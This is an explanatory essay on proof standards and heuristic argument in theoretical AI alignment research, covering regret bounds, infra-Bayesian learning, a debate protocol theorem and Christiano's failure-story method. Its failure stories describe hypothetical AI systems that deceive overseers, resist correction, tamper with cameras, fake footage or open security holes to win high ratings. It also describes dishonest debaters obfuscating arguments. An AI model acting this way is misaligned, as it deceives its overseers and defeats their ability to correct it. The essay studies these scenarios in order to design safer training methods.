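# Proof standards and heuristic argument in theoretical AI alignment research

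## What alignment theorists disagree about when they call a result finished

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers or users intend. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing systems. A smaller part relies on mathematics and argument, partly because the systems that worry its practitioners most do not exist yet and cannot be tested. Theorists disagree about when a result is finished.

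Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Suppose engineers train such a network, try it on a million inputs and see nothing dangerous. Alignment theorists disagree widely about what would settle that the network will not behave dangerously on the rare inputs the engineers never tried.

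More testing provides only limited assurance. If a system passes a million tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below three in a million. A system that answers a billion requests a day could still fail about three thousand times daily. The test inputs are also rarely a fair sample, since hostile users choose their inputs on purpose. Vanessa Kosoy works in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. She told Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, that an AI able to defend people against dangerous AI would have to operate far outside its training data, and that it is very unclear whether present algorithms would stay aligned there.

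Theorists offer four kinds of answer.

- Kosoy wants a theorem, which here means a precise claim about how some class of learning systems behaves, with a proof from stated assumptions.
- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), looks for a training method about which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in a badly misaligned system.
- Physicists tend to want a numerical estimate that scaling, limiting cases and experiment all support, which is how Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida treat neural networks in their textbook, though their subject is networks in general and not safety.
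- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued for "deconfusion", on which view the result is the ability to think about a question like this one without running into contradictions.

Few people hold only one of these views. MIRI has funded Kosoy's mathematics. Christiano regards a later stage of his own method as writing an argument that no failure story can exist. ARC also tries to write formal rules for arguments that fall short of proof.

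### Theorems, conjectures and two sorts of proof

A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions. A conjecture can be just as precise, and people may have excellent reasons to believe it, but nobody has proved it. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (Aberdein, 2019) collects examples of such reasons. One concerns Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture, which describes the spacing between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The first million zeros fit the conjecture poorly, so checking only those would have been misleading. The fit is close near zero number 10<sup>12</sup> and better still near number 10<sup>20</sup>.

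Other evidence comes from argument. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* gives a quick case for the twin primes conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Primes seem to fall at random and there are infinitely many of them, so every spacing, including two, should keep turning up. This makes the conjecture a reasonable bet but no more than that, because the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, since 2 is the only even prime. Arguments of this type are defeasible, meaning that a new consideration can overturn them without revealing an error in any step.

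Proofs can be informal or formal. An informal proof, the kind mathematicians write on blackboards and publish in journals, mixes ordinary language with symbols and omits steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof, or derivation, is a sequence of statements in an artificial language. Each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof without interpreting it. On what philosophers call the "Standard View", an informal proof is correct if somebody with enough patience could turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue against this view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*.

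Mathematicians have seldom written fully formal proofs. Scientific American's *Thinking about How and Why We Prove* describes a talk in which Thomas Hales surveyed the projects that produce them. His examples of mathematics short of that standard included the work of the geometer William Thurston and even the set theory volume by Bourbaki, the French group famous for its austerity. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston wrote that the standard of correctness a computer program needs to run at all is "a couple of orders of magnitude" above the standard for a valid published proof. He still thought mathematics was reliable, because mathematicians are good at spotting weak ideas even when they are poor at checking formal details.

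The last pair of terms is average case and worst case. A network that behaves dangerously on one input in a billion does very well on average but fails in the worst case, which covers every input, however rare. Christiano uses "worst case" more broadly, to cover ways the world might be as well as inputs. In *My research methodology* he observes that most techniques for avoiding severe misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks happen to learn and how they generalize. He wants a method that works "regardless of how the empirical facts shake out".

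### Wrong inferences and wrong statements

A theoretical result can fail in two ways, and the obvious one is a bad inference. In 1910 Max Dehn published a lemma about discs in three-dimensional spaces, but his proof contained an error, and nobody published a correct one until 1957.

In the other kind of failure, every inference is sound but the formal statement is about the wrong thing. According to Scientific American, mathematicians two centuries ago had a valid proof that all functions are continuous, because they had a narrower idea of a function than we do now. Today any rule that assigns each input an output is a function, including the rule that gives 0 for rational numbers and 1 for irrational ones, which is continuous nowhere.

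It is easy to see how this could happen to a result about the rare inputs. Let *N* be the network, *X* a set of inputs, and *C* a second program that labels outputs safe or dangerous. Suppose somebody proves:

> For every input *x* in *X*, *C* labels the output *N*(*x*) safe.

If the proof is also formal and a computer has checked it, then no input in *X*, however rare, yields an output that *C* would flag. But *C* may pass a message that persuades its reader to do something terrible. Users may send inputs outside *X*. *N* may leave out the rounding errors of the real hardware, or the tools that engineers later connect to the system. A proof checker cannot detect any of these problems, because it checks only whether the inferences are valid, not whether the formal statement matches what it is meant to describe.

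Theorems are still useful here, because a formal statement at least makes *C* and *X* explicit, so critics can attack them. The algebraic geometer Yuri Manin, whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, thought that missing or inadequate definitions cause more trouble in checking a proof than flawed arguments do. Kosoy similarly reports that she took the danger from AI seriously once she saw that the argument still held when she wrote values as a utility function and an agent as an optimizer of it.

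Experiments can also rest on unnoticed assumptions. One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes a puzzling measurement that was explained by an assumption the experimenters didn't know they had made, and suspects that some empirical alignment papers do not measure what their authors think. The essay itself is more hopeful about experiment. It separates work that people can evaluate through empirical feedback and formal methods from "conceptual" work, which is harder to judge. The two views are compatible, because a test or a proof makes part of a result easy to check, but choosing what to test or prove is still conceptual work. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes conceptual rigor, which concerns the clarity of basic terms, from epistemic rigor, which concerns how people establish claims made in those terms.

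### The 1993 dispute over speculative mathematics

Mathematicians have already argued publicly about finished and unfinished work, and much of that argument was about credit. In the early 1990s, physicists working on string theory and related subjects were making striking claims about knots and geometric spaces, often without proofs, and some mathematicians had begun to copy their approach. In July 1993, Jaffe and Quinn proposed ways to accommodate such work in *Theoretical mathematics*. They called the speculative phase of mathematics "theoretical" and the proving phase "rigorous", on the model of theoretical and experimental physics. They argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for science, because it makes claims reliable and the search for it leads to unexpected discoveries.

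They listed four dangers in speculation: it goes astray without correction from proof, it leaves later workers unsure which parts they can rely on, it misleads students, and it can create a "dead area". A dead area can form because mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result. If a famous theorist announces a theorem with only a sketch of a proof, whoever completes the proof gets little credit for "filling in the details of a theorem by X". The same work would get a good deal of credit as "verifying a conjecture of X" if the theorist had called the result a conjecture. So able people stay away, and the gap often closes years later as a by-product of work on topics where credit is still available. Their examples included Poincaré's 1895 paper on topology, after which the field took fifteen or twenty years to get going, and Thurston's geometrization theorem, a claim about the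 possible shapes of certain three-dimensional spaces.

As a remedy, they proposed that speculative papers carry a warning in the title or abstract and use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They wanted "a major share" of the credit, but not all of it, reserved for the rigorous work that validates a result. For openly stated conjectures, however, they wrote that the "primary credit" goes to whoever finds the proof.

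The journal printed fifteen replies in 1994, alongside a separate essay by Thurston. Palais, in *Editor's column*, explained that he had invited people whom the article named, some of them critically, and that his selection favoured dissent. The replies therefore don't represent general opinion, but their objections about credit are specific. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that authors should separate proved results from heuristic ones, but denied that whoever proves a result automatically deserves more of the credit. André Weil deserves considerable credit for the conjectures that Deligne and Grothendieck proved. W. V. D. Hodge still received the credit for his theory of harmonic forms, although his own proof was faulty and better analysts repaired it. For Atiyah, the division of credit depends on how much of the achievement lay in the ideas and how much in the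 technique.

Albert Schwarz also argued that no fixed rule can be fair, because in some parts of quantum field theory the rigorous proof is often a hundred times harder than the heuristic one, while elsewhere the final step needs only a careful student. He thought the label "conjecture" was too coarse as well. In 1987 he had conjectured that a certain knot invariant comes from quantum field theory, and a year later Edward Witten gave a brilliant heuristic argument for it. Under the Jaffe–Quinn rules, both contributions counted as conjectures. Schwarz proposed a graded vocabulary that would distinguish claims whose details somebody could supply from claims that still need a new idea. Daniel Friedan doubted that there was a problem to solve. He argued that rigorous work already earns substantial credit when it refutes an idea, is very hard, or contributes its own ideas, and he asked whether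 pedestrian proofs should earn more.

The historian Jeremy Gray, who was on the whole sympathetic to the labelling scheme, gave perhaps the most awkward reply to it. As far as Gray knew, the people in the cautionary tales had done their best to publish correct statements and believed they had proofs. A rule that asks people to label speculation doesn't help when they mistake their speculation for a proof.

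Thurston thought that mathematicians produce human understanding and that theorems are one means to it. He saw the unease over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem as a sign of this. People had little doubt about the result, but they wanted a proof they could understand. The same complaint could be made about proofs that AI systems write. Thurston also compared two episodes from his own career. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published them properly. Within a couple of years the field emptied. Newcomers found the papers hard to get into and saw few theorems left to prove. When he later worked on geometrization, he mailed informal notes to about 1,200 people, explained his ways of thinking and was slow to publish full proofs. This left other people room to earn credit, and the field flourished.

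Two recollections by Thurston, an exceptional mathematician, do not prove a rule, and the second is disputed. Jaffe and Quinn had called his geometrization claim a roadblock, and Borel also suspected that the lack of complete proofs had done harm in that case. Yet in both Thurston's story about foliations and the Jaffe–Quinn story about dead areas, people leave a subject because they think somebody else has taken the credit, which can happen whether or not that person supplied the proofs.

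Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that Thurston was generalizing from unusual abilities, and that most mathematicians have only the literature because they don't take part in the conversations where experts share what they really think. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts accepted in outline long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that those details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The experts turned out to be right, but the proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year.

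Though the debate was heated, both sides wanted theorems with proofs. Mac Lane, the strictest of the respondents ("It is not mathematics until it is finally proved"), recalled an evening in Riyadh when he and Atiyah compared their very different ways of working and fully agreed on that goal. Alignment theorists have no such agreement. Their results also have to hold for machines, so they face Glimm's demand that work between disciplines meet the standards of both, with valid reasoning and hypotheses that are true of the world.

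Alignment theorists also can't count on having forty-seven years to repair a lemma. According to Petillo's account of the interview, Kosoy said that MIRI had turned to public outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained to develop the theory. But she expected several decades before AI posed an existential risk, and thought foundational mathematics was the best use of whatever time remained.

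## The case for theorems

Kosoy's argument for theorems starts from the limits of trial and error. Companies test today's chatbots and patch the faults they find. She told Petillo this will probably keep working well enough for commercial purposes. It stops working when a single failure could kill everybody, because "once everyone is dead, the trial is over". Somebody then has to predict how a system will behave in conditions nobody has tested.

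Measurements alone are a poor basis for such predictions. A trend can hold for years and then break at a threshold beyond the data, or developers can switch to a kind of algorithm to which the trend never applied. Kosoy compares AI with climate change, where scientists also forecast conditions that nobody has observed but have physics to explain why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without physics, they would have only a correlation, and people could argue forever about its cause. She thinks AI researchers are in roughly that position. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same worry in machine learning terms: a model can do well on the measure it was trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting.

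An algorithm is a mathematical object, so people can study it before running it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy writes that a proof of alignment within a model would reduce the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, though it would not bring absolute confidence. She prefers that to a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an assumption.

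She goes further in the interview and says it is very plausible that mathematics and existing science could answer all the questions without new data, although she wants experiments too. Deep learning is a difficult case for that claim, because people found out by experiment that it works. Theorems show that training a neural network is intractable for arbitrary data, yet training usually succeeds on real problems. Presumably the real world has some property that makes it learnable, but nobody has managed to state that property mathematically.

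Other alignment researchers reject the premise about trial and error. Some expect milder failures with the same underlying causes to come before any catastrophe, which would leave time to understand and fix them. Others say that if we have only one attempt, we should look for a way to get more. Defenders of proof answer that a weak system can pursue a decent stand-in for what people want, but that the stand-in can diverge from the real goal once the system is clever enough to find loopholes. The case for theorems is much stronger if some serious failures have no small early version, though nobody has proved that such failures exist.

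### A regret bound for two levers

Most of the guarantees that Kosoy looks for are regret bounds. A regret bound is a proved limit on how much worse a learning algorithm does than the best strategy in a comparison class. The simplest example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Every pull pays something between 0 and 1. Each lever has a fixed average payout, which the player doesn't know. Over *T* pulls,

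> regret = *T* × (average payout of the better lever) − (expected total winnings).

A standard algorithm scores each lever and always pulls the one with the higher score. The score is the lever's average payout so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln *T* / *n*), where *n* is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that lever. A rarely pulled lever has a large bonus, so the algorithm keeps returning to it.

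The proof is short. With very high probability, each observed average stays within its bonus of the true average. Suppose the worse lever's true average is lower by a gap Δ. The algorithm can then pick that lever only while Δ is at most twice its bonus, that is, while *n* is at most 8 ln *T* / Δ². Each of these pulls adds Δ to the loss, so the total loss is at most about 8 ln *T* / Δ. The loss also can't exceed Δ*T*, the loss from pulling the worse lever every time. The smaller of these two limits is largest when they are equal, so the loss is at most about √(8*T* ln *T*) whatever the gap. For *K* levers, similar reasoning gives a bound of order √(*KT* ln *T*).

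With two levers and 10,000 pulls, √(*KT* ln *T*) is about 429, or 0.043 per pull. "Of order" means that this omits a constant factor, and the proof above gives about 858. Over a million pulls, the same formula gives about 5,257, or 0.005 per pull, again without the constant. The average loss shrinks towards zero as the number of pulls grows, whatever the two levers pay.

The bound is less useful in the short run. If the gap is 0.1, the proof limits the loss over 10,000 pulls to about 740, but a player who chose levers by tossing a coin would lose only 500. Over a million pulls, the proof limits the loss to about 1,100, while the coin-tosser would lose 50,000. A correct theorem can therefore be useless at one scale and very strong at another, so one has to put in the numbers to know whether it helps at a given scale.

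For Kosoy, regret bounds are also how one would prove that a system is aligned. If the reward measures what people want, an algorithm with low regret does nearly as well by their standards as the best strategy in the comparison class. But even the two-lever theorem assumes a good deal:

- The payouts measure what people care about, and the algorithm observes them correctly.
- Each lever's distribution of payouts stays fixed.
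- No pull changes what later pulls can earn.
- The computer runs the algorithm as written, and nothing outside tampers with it.
- Always pulling the better lever is a good enough standard. If both levers do harm, low regret is no comfort.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The third assumption fails whenever an action is irreversible. Kosoy calls such actions traps, and her example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has two possible worlds. In one, action A puts the agent permanently in a bad state, and action B puts it permanently in a good state. In the other, the results are swapped. The agent can find out which world it is in only by acting.

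Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0, and the agent chooses A with probability *p*. Over 10,000 steps, its regret is 10,000*p* in the first world and 10,000(1 − *p*) in the second. Whatever *p* is, one of these is at least 5,000, an average of at least 0.5 per step, and a longer run doesn't lower that average. No algorithm can avoid this, so no useful regret bound covers both worlds. The real world has many traps, and one of her examples is jumping off a cliff.

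Environments without traps can still be hard to learn. For example, a terminal might give no reward until the agent types a particular 40-digit binary password, but let it start again after every mistake, so that nothing is irreversible. This environment takes only a few lines to describe, and an agent that knows the password can collect the reward in about 40 steps, but one that doesn't needs about 550 billion attempts on average. So a good regret bound can't depend only on how simple the environment is and how quickly an informed agent could get from one state to another.

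In a reply to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy says that she makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. She followed this method in her work on traps. In delegative reinforcement learning, the AI sometimes hands control to a human adviser and learns from them which actions are safe. An earlier version assumed that the adviser's most likely choice was always the best action, while the later one assumes only that the adviser sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap.

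That is still a lot to ask of a person. One critic pointed out that an adviser who acts sensibly alone may not do so after the AI has begun changing the world, for example by starting to build a nuclear reactor that the adviser doesn't understand. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and suggested that the adviser keep a written record of their reasoning, which the AI would also have to keep up. An adviser who would never build a reactor without an explanation would then always get one. At the time she had no formal analysis of the idea.

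Another approach starts from a set of actions that people already know to be safe. Exploring those may reveal further safe actions, which may reveal others in turn. The theorem would then compare the agent with the best strategy that uses only actions it could discover safely in this way. This is a weaker standard than the best strategy overall, but an agent could meet it.

Some critics would give up regret bounds for civilization-scale decisions and ask only that an agent do well on average, given a sensible prior (its starting probabilities for what the world might be like). Kosoy objects that we live in one world, not in an average of many. She also worries about paranoid priors. An agent that thinks raising its left arm might well send it to hell will never raise the arm, so it will never learn that it was wrong. Her critics answer that evolution tried many priors and kept those that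 suited our world, so a good prior doesn't need a guarantee that covers every world. I think both sides have a point. No regret bound can cover all worlds, but a good average is of little use to anyone living in a world where the agent does badly.

### Learning when every hypothesis is incomplete

An ordinary Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. The usual guarantees assume that one hypothesis on the list is true, which learning theorists call realizability. This assumption is almost certainly false for an agent in the real world, because the world is far more complicated than the agent and contains other agents. For example, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends.

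Infra-Bayesian theory, which Kosoy developed with collaborators, is an attempt to do without complete hypotheses. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions. It can make a definite claim about some features of the world and no claim about the rest. The agent judges each strategy by the worst expected result across the set:

> value of a hypothesis Φ = max over strategies π of (min over distributions μ in Φ of the expected utility of π under μ).

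In another version of the two-lever example, a program too complicated for the agent to simulate controls the payouts. The agent has a partial but true description that puts lever A's expected payout on any pull between 0.4 and 0.7, and lever B's between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst case is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent pulls B and can count on an expected total of at least 5,000 over 10,000 pulls. A learner that starts with several such descriptions, without knowing which are true, has to come close to the value that a true one guarantees.

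This caution can reduce the agent's reward. If lever A in fact yielded 0.7 throughout, always pulling it would have earned 7,000, while lever B could have earned at most 6,000. Infra-Bayesian regret does not count that shortfall, because it compares the agent's reward with the guaranteed 5,000. The guarantee is weaker than before, though it now requires only that one of the agent's partial descriptions be true, not a complete one.

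The theory also handles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle for standard accounts of rational choice. A player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the $1,000 behind. The player can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the player, so no complete hypothesis is available. Kosoy told Petillo that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in such problems.

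The regret bounds cover much simpler settings than those that worry alignment researchers. Kosoy proved some in a master's thesis on linear bandits, which are slot machines with many levers whose average payouts follow a linear formula. She describes the thesis mainly as strengthening confidence that the approach is viable. Her 2023 list of open problems included extending the results to full reinforcement learning, where actions affect later situations, and working out how much computation the learning would take. Traps remain a separate problem. The work is continuing, and the posts linked from *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* include October 2025 lectures and a January 2026 call for people to mentor.

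### A conditional theorem about debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about debate, a training method that people could try on language models. Two AI systems argue over a question too hard for a human judge. They break it into smaller questions until they reach one that a person can answer, and that answer decides the rewards.

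Earlier versions of debate had a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime. Alice nevertheless divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't say which without factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. He therefore loses the debate even though he knows that Alice is wrong.

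In the new protocol, Bob gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to choose a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If exactly one of the ten claims is false and Bob can't tell which, he can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can't tell either, so she will probably choose a true claim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it will be small in that case. They then debate the chosen claim in the same way, for higher stakes, until they reach a question for the human judge.

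The theorem has two parts. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, even a dishonest one, some Bob using only moderately more computation than Alice can limit her average reward to roughly what her share of correct answers would earn. Completeness means that an honest Alice can secure a positive expected reward against every Bob, but only if she can break the question into subclaims that she can answer correctly and that stably support her conclusion.

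A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every probability distribution over the answers. The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a certain drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten separate doubts of one per cent can add up to ten per cent. Long arguments in which every step matters therefore have a high ρ, even when they are correct. The protocol's soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a lack of stability can make it reject good arguments but not accept bad ones.

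A corollary covers equilibria in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy after Alice has committed to hers. With ρ = 4, three levels of subclaims below the main question, and an error parameter of 1 per cent, Alice answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly at equilibrium, provided that the conditions on her arguments hold for all but about 4 questions in 100,000. Each extra level shrinks Alice's secured reward by a factor of ρ, and the conditions tighten at the same rate. Bob's computation grows very fast with the number of subclaims at each step. One factor in the bound on his computation is 128 with two subclaims per step and about 10 billion with ten.

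Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave three conditions to be tested by experiment. Real training would have to reach something like the equilibrium, real questions would need stable decompositions, and the models would have to know the answers to their own subclaims. The proof also assumes that the human answers the final question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also offer a useful check for trainers, who can measure whether Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold, as it should if she can't find suitable arguments. However, the check depends on Bob being strong enough, and the theorem shows only that such a Bob exists, not that training will produce him.

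The result also does not solve the problem of rare inputs. It concerns average accuracy over some distribution of questions, and an error rate of up to 5 per cent still allows a dangerous answer to one question in a billion.

The preprint appeared in June 2025 with an error in its main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one limits changes in each subclaim's probability taken by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. The repair took months, compared with decades for the flawed proof of Dehn's lemma.

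### Unrealistic assumptions

The debate theorem depends on conditions that nobody has established for real systems, and sceptics of the theorem standard think this will be true of any theorem worth having. One of them told Kosoy that in a complex real environment, you can either prove nothing or prove something from assumptions that don't hold.

He gave the example of bridges, some of which have fallen because wind or marching feet shook them at their natural frequency, an effect called resonance. Before engineers had seen this happen, some bridges were unsafe, so no sound proof could have shown that they were safe. Engineers who tried to prove it would either have failed or have assumed the dangerous forces away without noticing.

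Kosoy answered that resonance appears in the simplest mathematical model of something that vibrates, so they could have learned of it from theory. She also argued that a good theorem can cover dangers its author has never heard of. If engineers prove that a bridge withstands every force up to a certain size, at every frequency in a certain range, then resonance within those limits won't bring it down, even if they don't know what resonance is. They still have to be right about the limits. This seems to me a good answer for bridges, where engineers can measure wind and traffic. It is harder to say what the limits would be for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

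The sceptic also pointed out that people often extrapolate successfully without theorems. Programmers, for example, write code for new problems and seldom prove it correct. Kosoy replied that when she writes a simple program, she could turn her reasoning into a proof if asked, much as mathematicians could fill in the steps they omit. For harder tasks, such as fitting a rotation to data or controlling a machine, she chooses algorithms because somebody has proved that they work under certain conditions. These conditions are often only approximately true. When the stakes justify the effort, engineers can calculate how much a given departure from the conditions would change the result, then check that the real departures are smaller.

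Their other disagreement was about time. The sceptic imagined having to say whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each toss with a probability of 1 per cent. Another is perfect, but there is only an even chance of finishing it in time. The unreliable machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. Betting on the perfect one, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time. The example shows how the less rigorous plan can be the safer one, though the result depends on the numbers and he didn't offer it as a realistic model of AI. Kosoy accepted that under time pressure a mixture of imperfect models, data and informal argument might be the best available, but she didn't see why anyone should settle for that so early.

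A related worry is that developers who insist on proofs will lose to those who don't. In another discussion, a commenter compared two blockchain platforms, Ethereum and Cardano. Ethereum grew quickly and suffered hacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Cardano, which an Ethereum co-founder helped start, prioritized formal verification and has not overtaken Ethereum. Ethereum also came first, as the commenter admitted, so the comparison is weak evidence about proofs, though it suggests that customers may not value them much.

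The same discussion included another example of a true theorem about the wrong thing. Suppose a team proves that its training process yields a safe system, using equations that describe training as a smooth curve, but real training moves in small jumps. Where the curve could go either of two ways, a jump may send the system down a different path from the one the equations predict. The defender of theorems replied that mathematicians should start with simple results and modest assumptions, test them against real systems, and build further only on those that survive.

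One participant said he would be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture was true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the evidence for it is very strong. A theorem of the form "if *X*, then this system is safe" is useful whenever people are much more confident of *X* than they were of the system's safety. If they are 99 per cent confident of *X*, and the proof and its definition of safety are sound, they should be at least 99 per cent confident that the system is safe.

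Cryptographers already rely on unproven conjectures. The security of the widely used RSA system depends on factoring large numbers being hard. Nobody has proved that it is, but many people have tried and failed to find an efficient method. Kosoy takes cryptography as her model and would accept well-supported conjectures about AI in the same role. She adds that a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday.

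In alignment, the assumption *X* is usually a list of claims about people, training and hardware rather than a single famous conjecture, and doubts about those claims accumulate. If a theorem needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent.

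## The case for worst-case reasoning without proof

Christiano, like Kosoy, wants a method that will work in untested conditions, but he looks for failure stories instead of proofs. He mainly worries about what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. If he can tell a plausible story in which a method produces such a system, he changes the method or drops it, even if he doubts it would happen. He also rejects methods that are uncompetitive, meaning that they cost much more or work much worse than the unsafe alternative. Without that condition, a system that does nothing would solve the problem.

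### From human feedback to imitative generalization

In *My research methodology*, Christiano illustrates this with three proposals, each meant to repair the one before.

He starts with human feedback. An AI system learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for plans that people would rate highly.

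In the failure story, the system comes to understand the world better than its raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways the raters can't see, and the system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. Faked footage can look better than any future the system could actually produce, so the search picks a plan that fakes the footage. One commenter retold this with goblins as raters who reward a robot for the assembled furniture they see and lose track of anything that leaves their sight. The robot turns off its cameras and drags in furniture from the office next door, and the goblins conclude that it can make furniture by magic.

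Christiano thinks this kind of failure is pretty likely eventually but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world. He checks this by adding details, which may reveal that the story is incoherent. For example, the system might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker.

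The next proposal, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants that can point out consequences they missed. In Christiano's story of how this fails, which also applies to debate as it stood in 2021, the system learns a model of physics by searching through many candidates for one that predicts its videos well. That model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. The search is too large to repeat for every question and produces too many intermediate results to store, so there seems to be no way to divide the work among assistants. Developers who refuse to use the model will lose to competitors who do, but using it may produce a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and the assistants can't warn the developers.

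Imitative generalization instead searches for a model that people can understand, with help from assistants, and use to predict the videos themselves. They might then be able to tell from the model whether somebody is hacking the camera.

In Christiano's first story against this idea, the system describes the world atom by atom. The computer that stores the videos is made of atoms too, so the system learns to read the videos directly from the simulated computer. Specifying which atoms make up a person or a camera would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so a search that favours simple models would leave this out. People would then have a model that predicts the videos but doesn't identify the things they care about.

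That story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. In Christiano's revised story, the system has to reason about some things in broad terms, but those terms could still be lower-level than ours, or alien, which would cause the same difficulty. He thought this version was probably possible, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

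So refuting one story does not show that a proposal works, because the mistake may lie in a detail that the difficulty doesn't depend on. If a story conflicts with a broader claim about the world that he is willing to rely on, he may adopt that claim as an assumption and reject every story that violates it. These assumptions serve the same purpose as a theorem's assumptions, but he adds them as the need arises.

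### What would count as success

Computer scientists use a similar loop to write programs automatically, as one commenter pointed out. The aim is to find a proposal *x* that is safe in every plausible world *y*:

> there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *x* is safe in *y*.

One method is to start with any proposal *x*, look for a world where it fails, add that world to a list, find a new *x* that is safe in every world on the list, and repeat. This is easier than dealing with all proposals and all worlds at once. The loop ends when there is no world where the current *x* fails, which software can sometimes establish for small programs. In Christiano's version, people stop when they can't think of another such world, which is weaker evidence that *x* is safe.

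Christiano would count two outcomes as success. The first is an algorithm, precise enough to program, for which he still can't tell a failure story. Researchers should then build it and test it. He put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25–50 per cent. The second is a general story about why alignment might be impossible, which would show what extra facts about the world any working method would need.

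Even the first outcome would fall short of a theorem. "I don't expect to literally have a proof-of-safety," Christiano writes. At best he expects convincing arguments, plus some years in which people try to find a plausible failure story and can't. Wei Dai, another alignment theorist, asked what else he would want before such a system could become superintelligent. Christiano's answer included proofs of whatever properties can be proved, tests on hostile inputs, and training runs made as unfavourable as possible without breaking the argument for safety. He expects this applied work to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work.

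Christiano says his optimism comes largely from intuition. He says that people who work on problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve them or learn why they can't. He also feels that an AI system searching for ways to kill its makers must result from an avoidable design mistake, much like software that starts logging your keystrokes when you open a malicious file. One critic objected that any simple scheme we could write down today would produce this failure, so calling it strange is misleading. Christiano softened his wording but kept the view.

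The method's main attraction is speed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that they can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to program and test one, and that they can study problems today's models are too weak to show. Proof is also slow because it requires making every definition precise. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say they very rarely need full precision to see whether a counterexample works. They compare this to mathematicians who leave a proof informal because they expect it could be formalized. If they try to make an idea precise and can't, they count that as a failure.

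One commenter thought the claim about speed was misleading because a single failure story is enough to reject a proposal, but accepting a proposal means dealing with every plausible failure story. Christiano replied that researchers can move quickly until they reach a proposal that is hard to fault, and he thought they were a long way from that. His reply seems right about the early stages, but it gives no estimate of how long the last stage would take.

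### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021, partly to demonstrate the method. Its main example is an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. As in the human feedback proposal, people judge the system's predicted videos, but some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A system that correctly predicts the faked footage must in some sense have worked out that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

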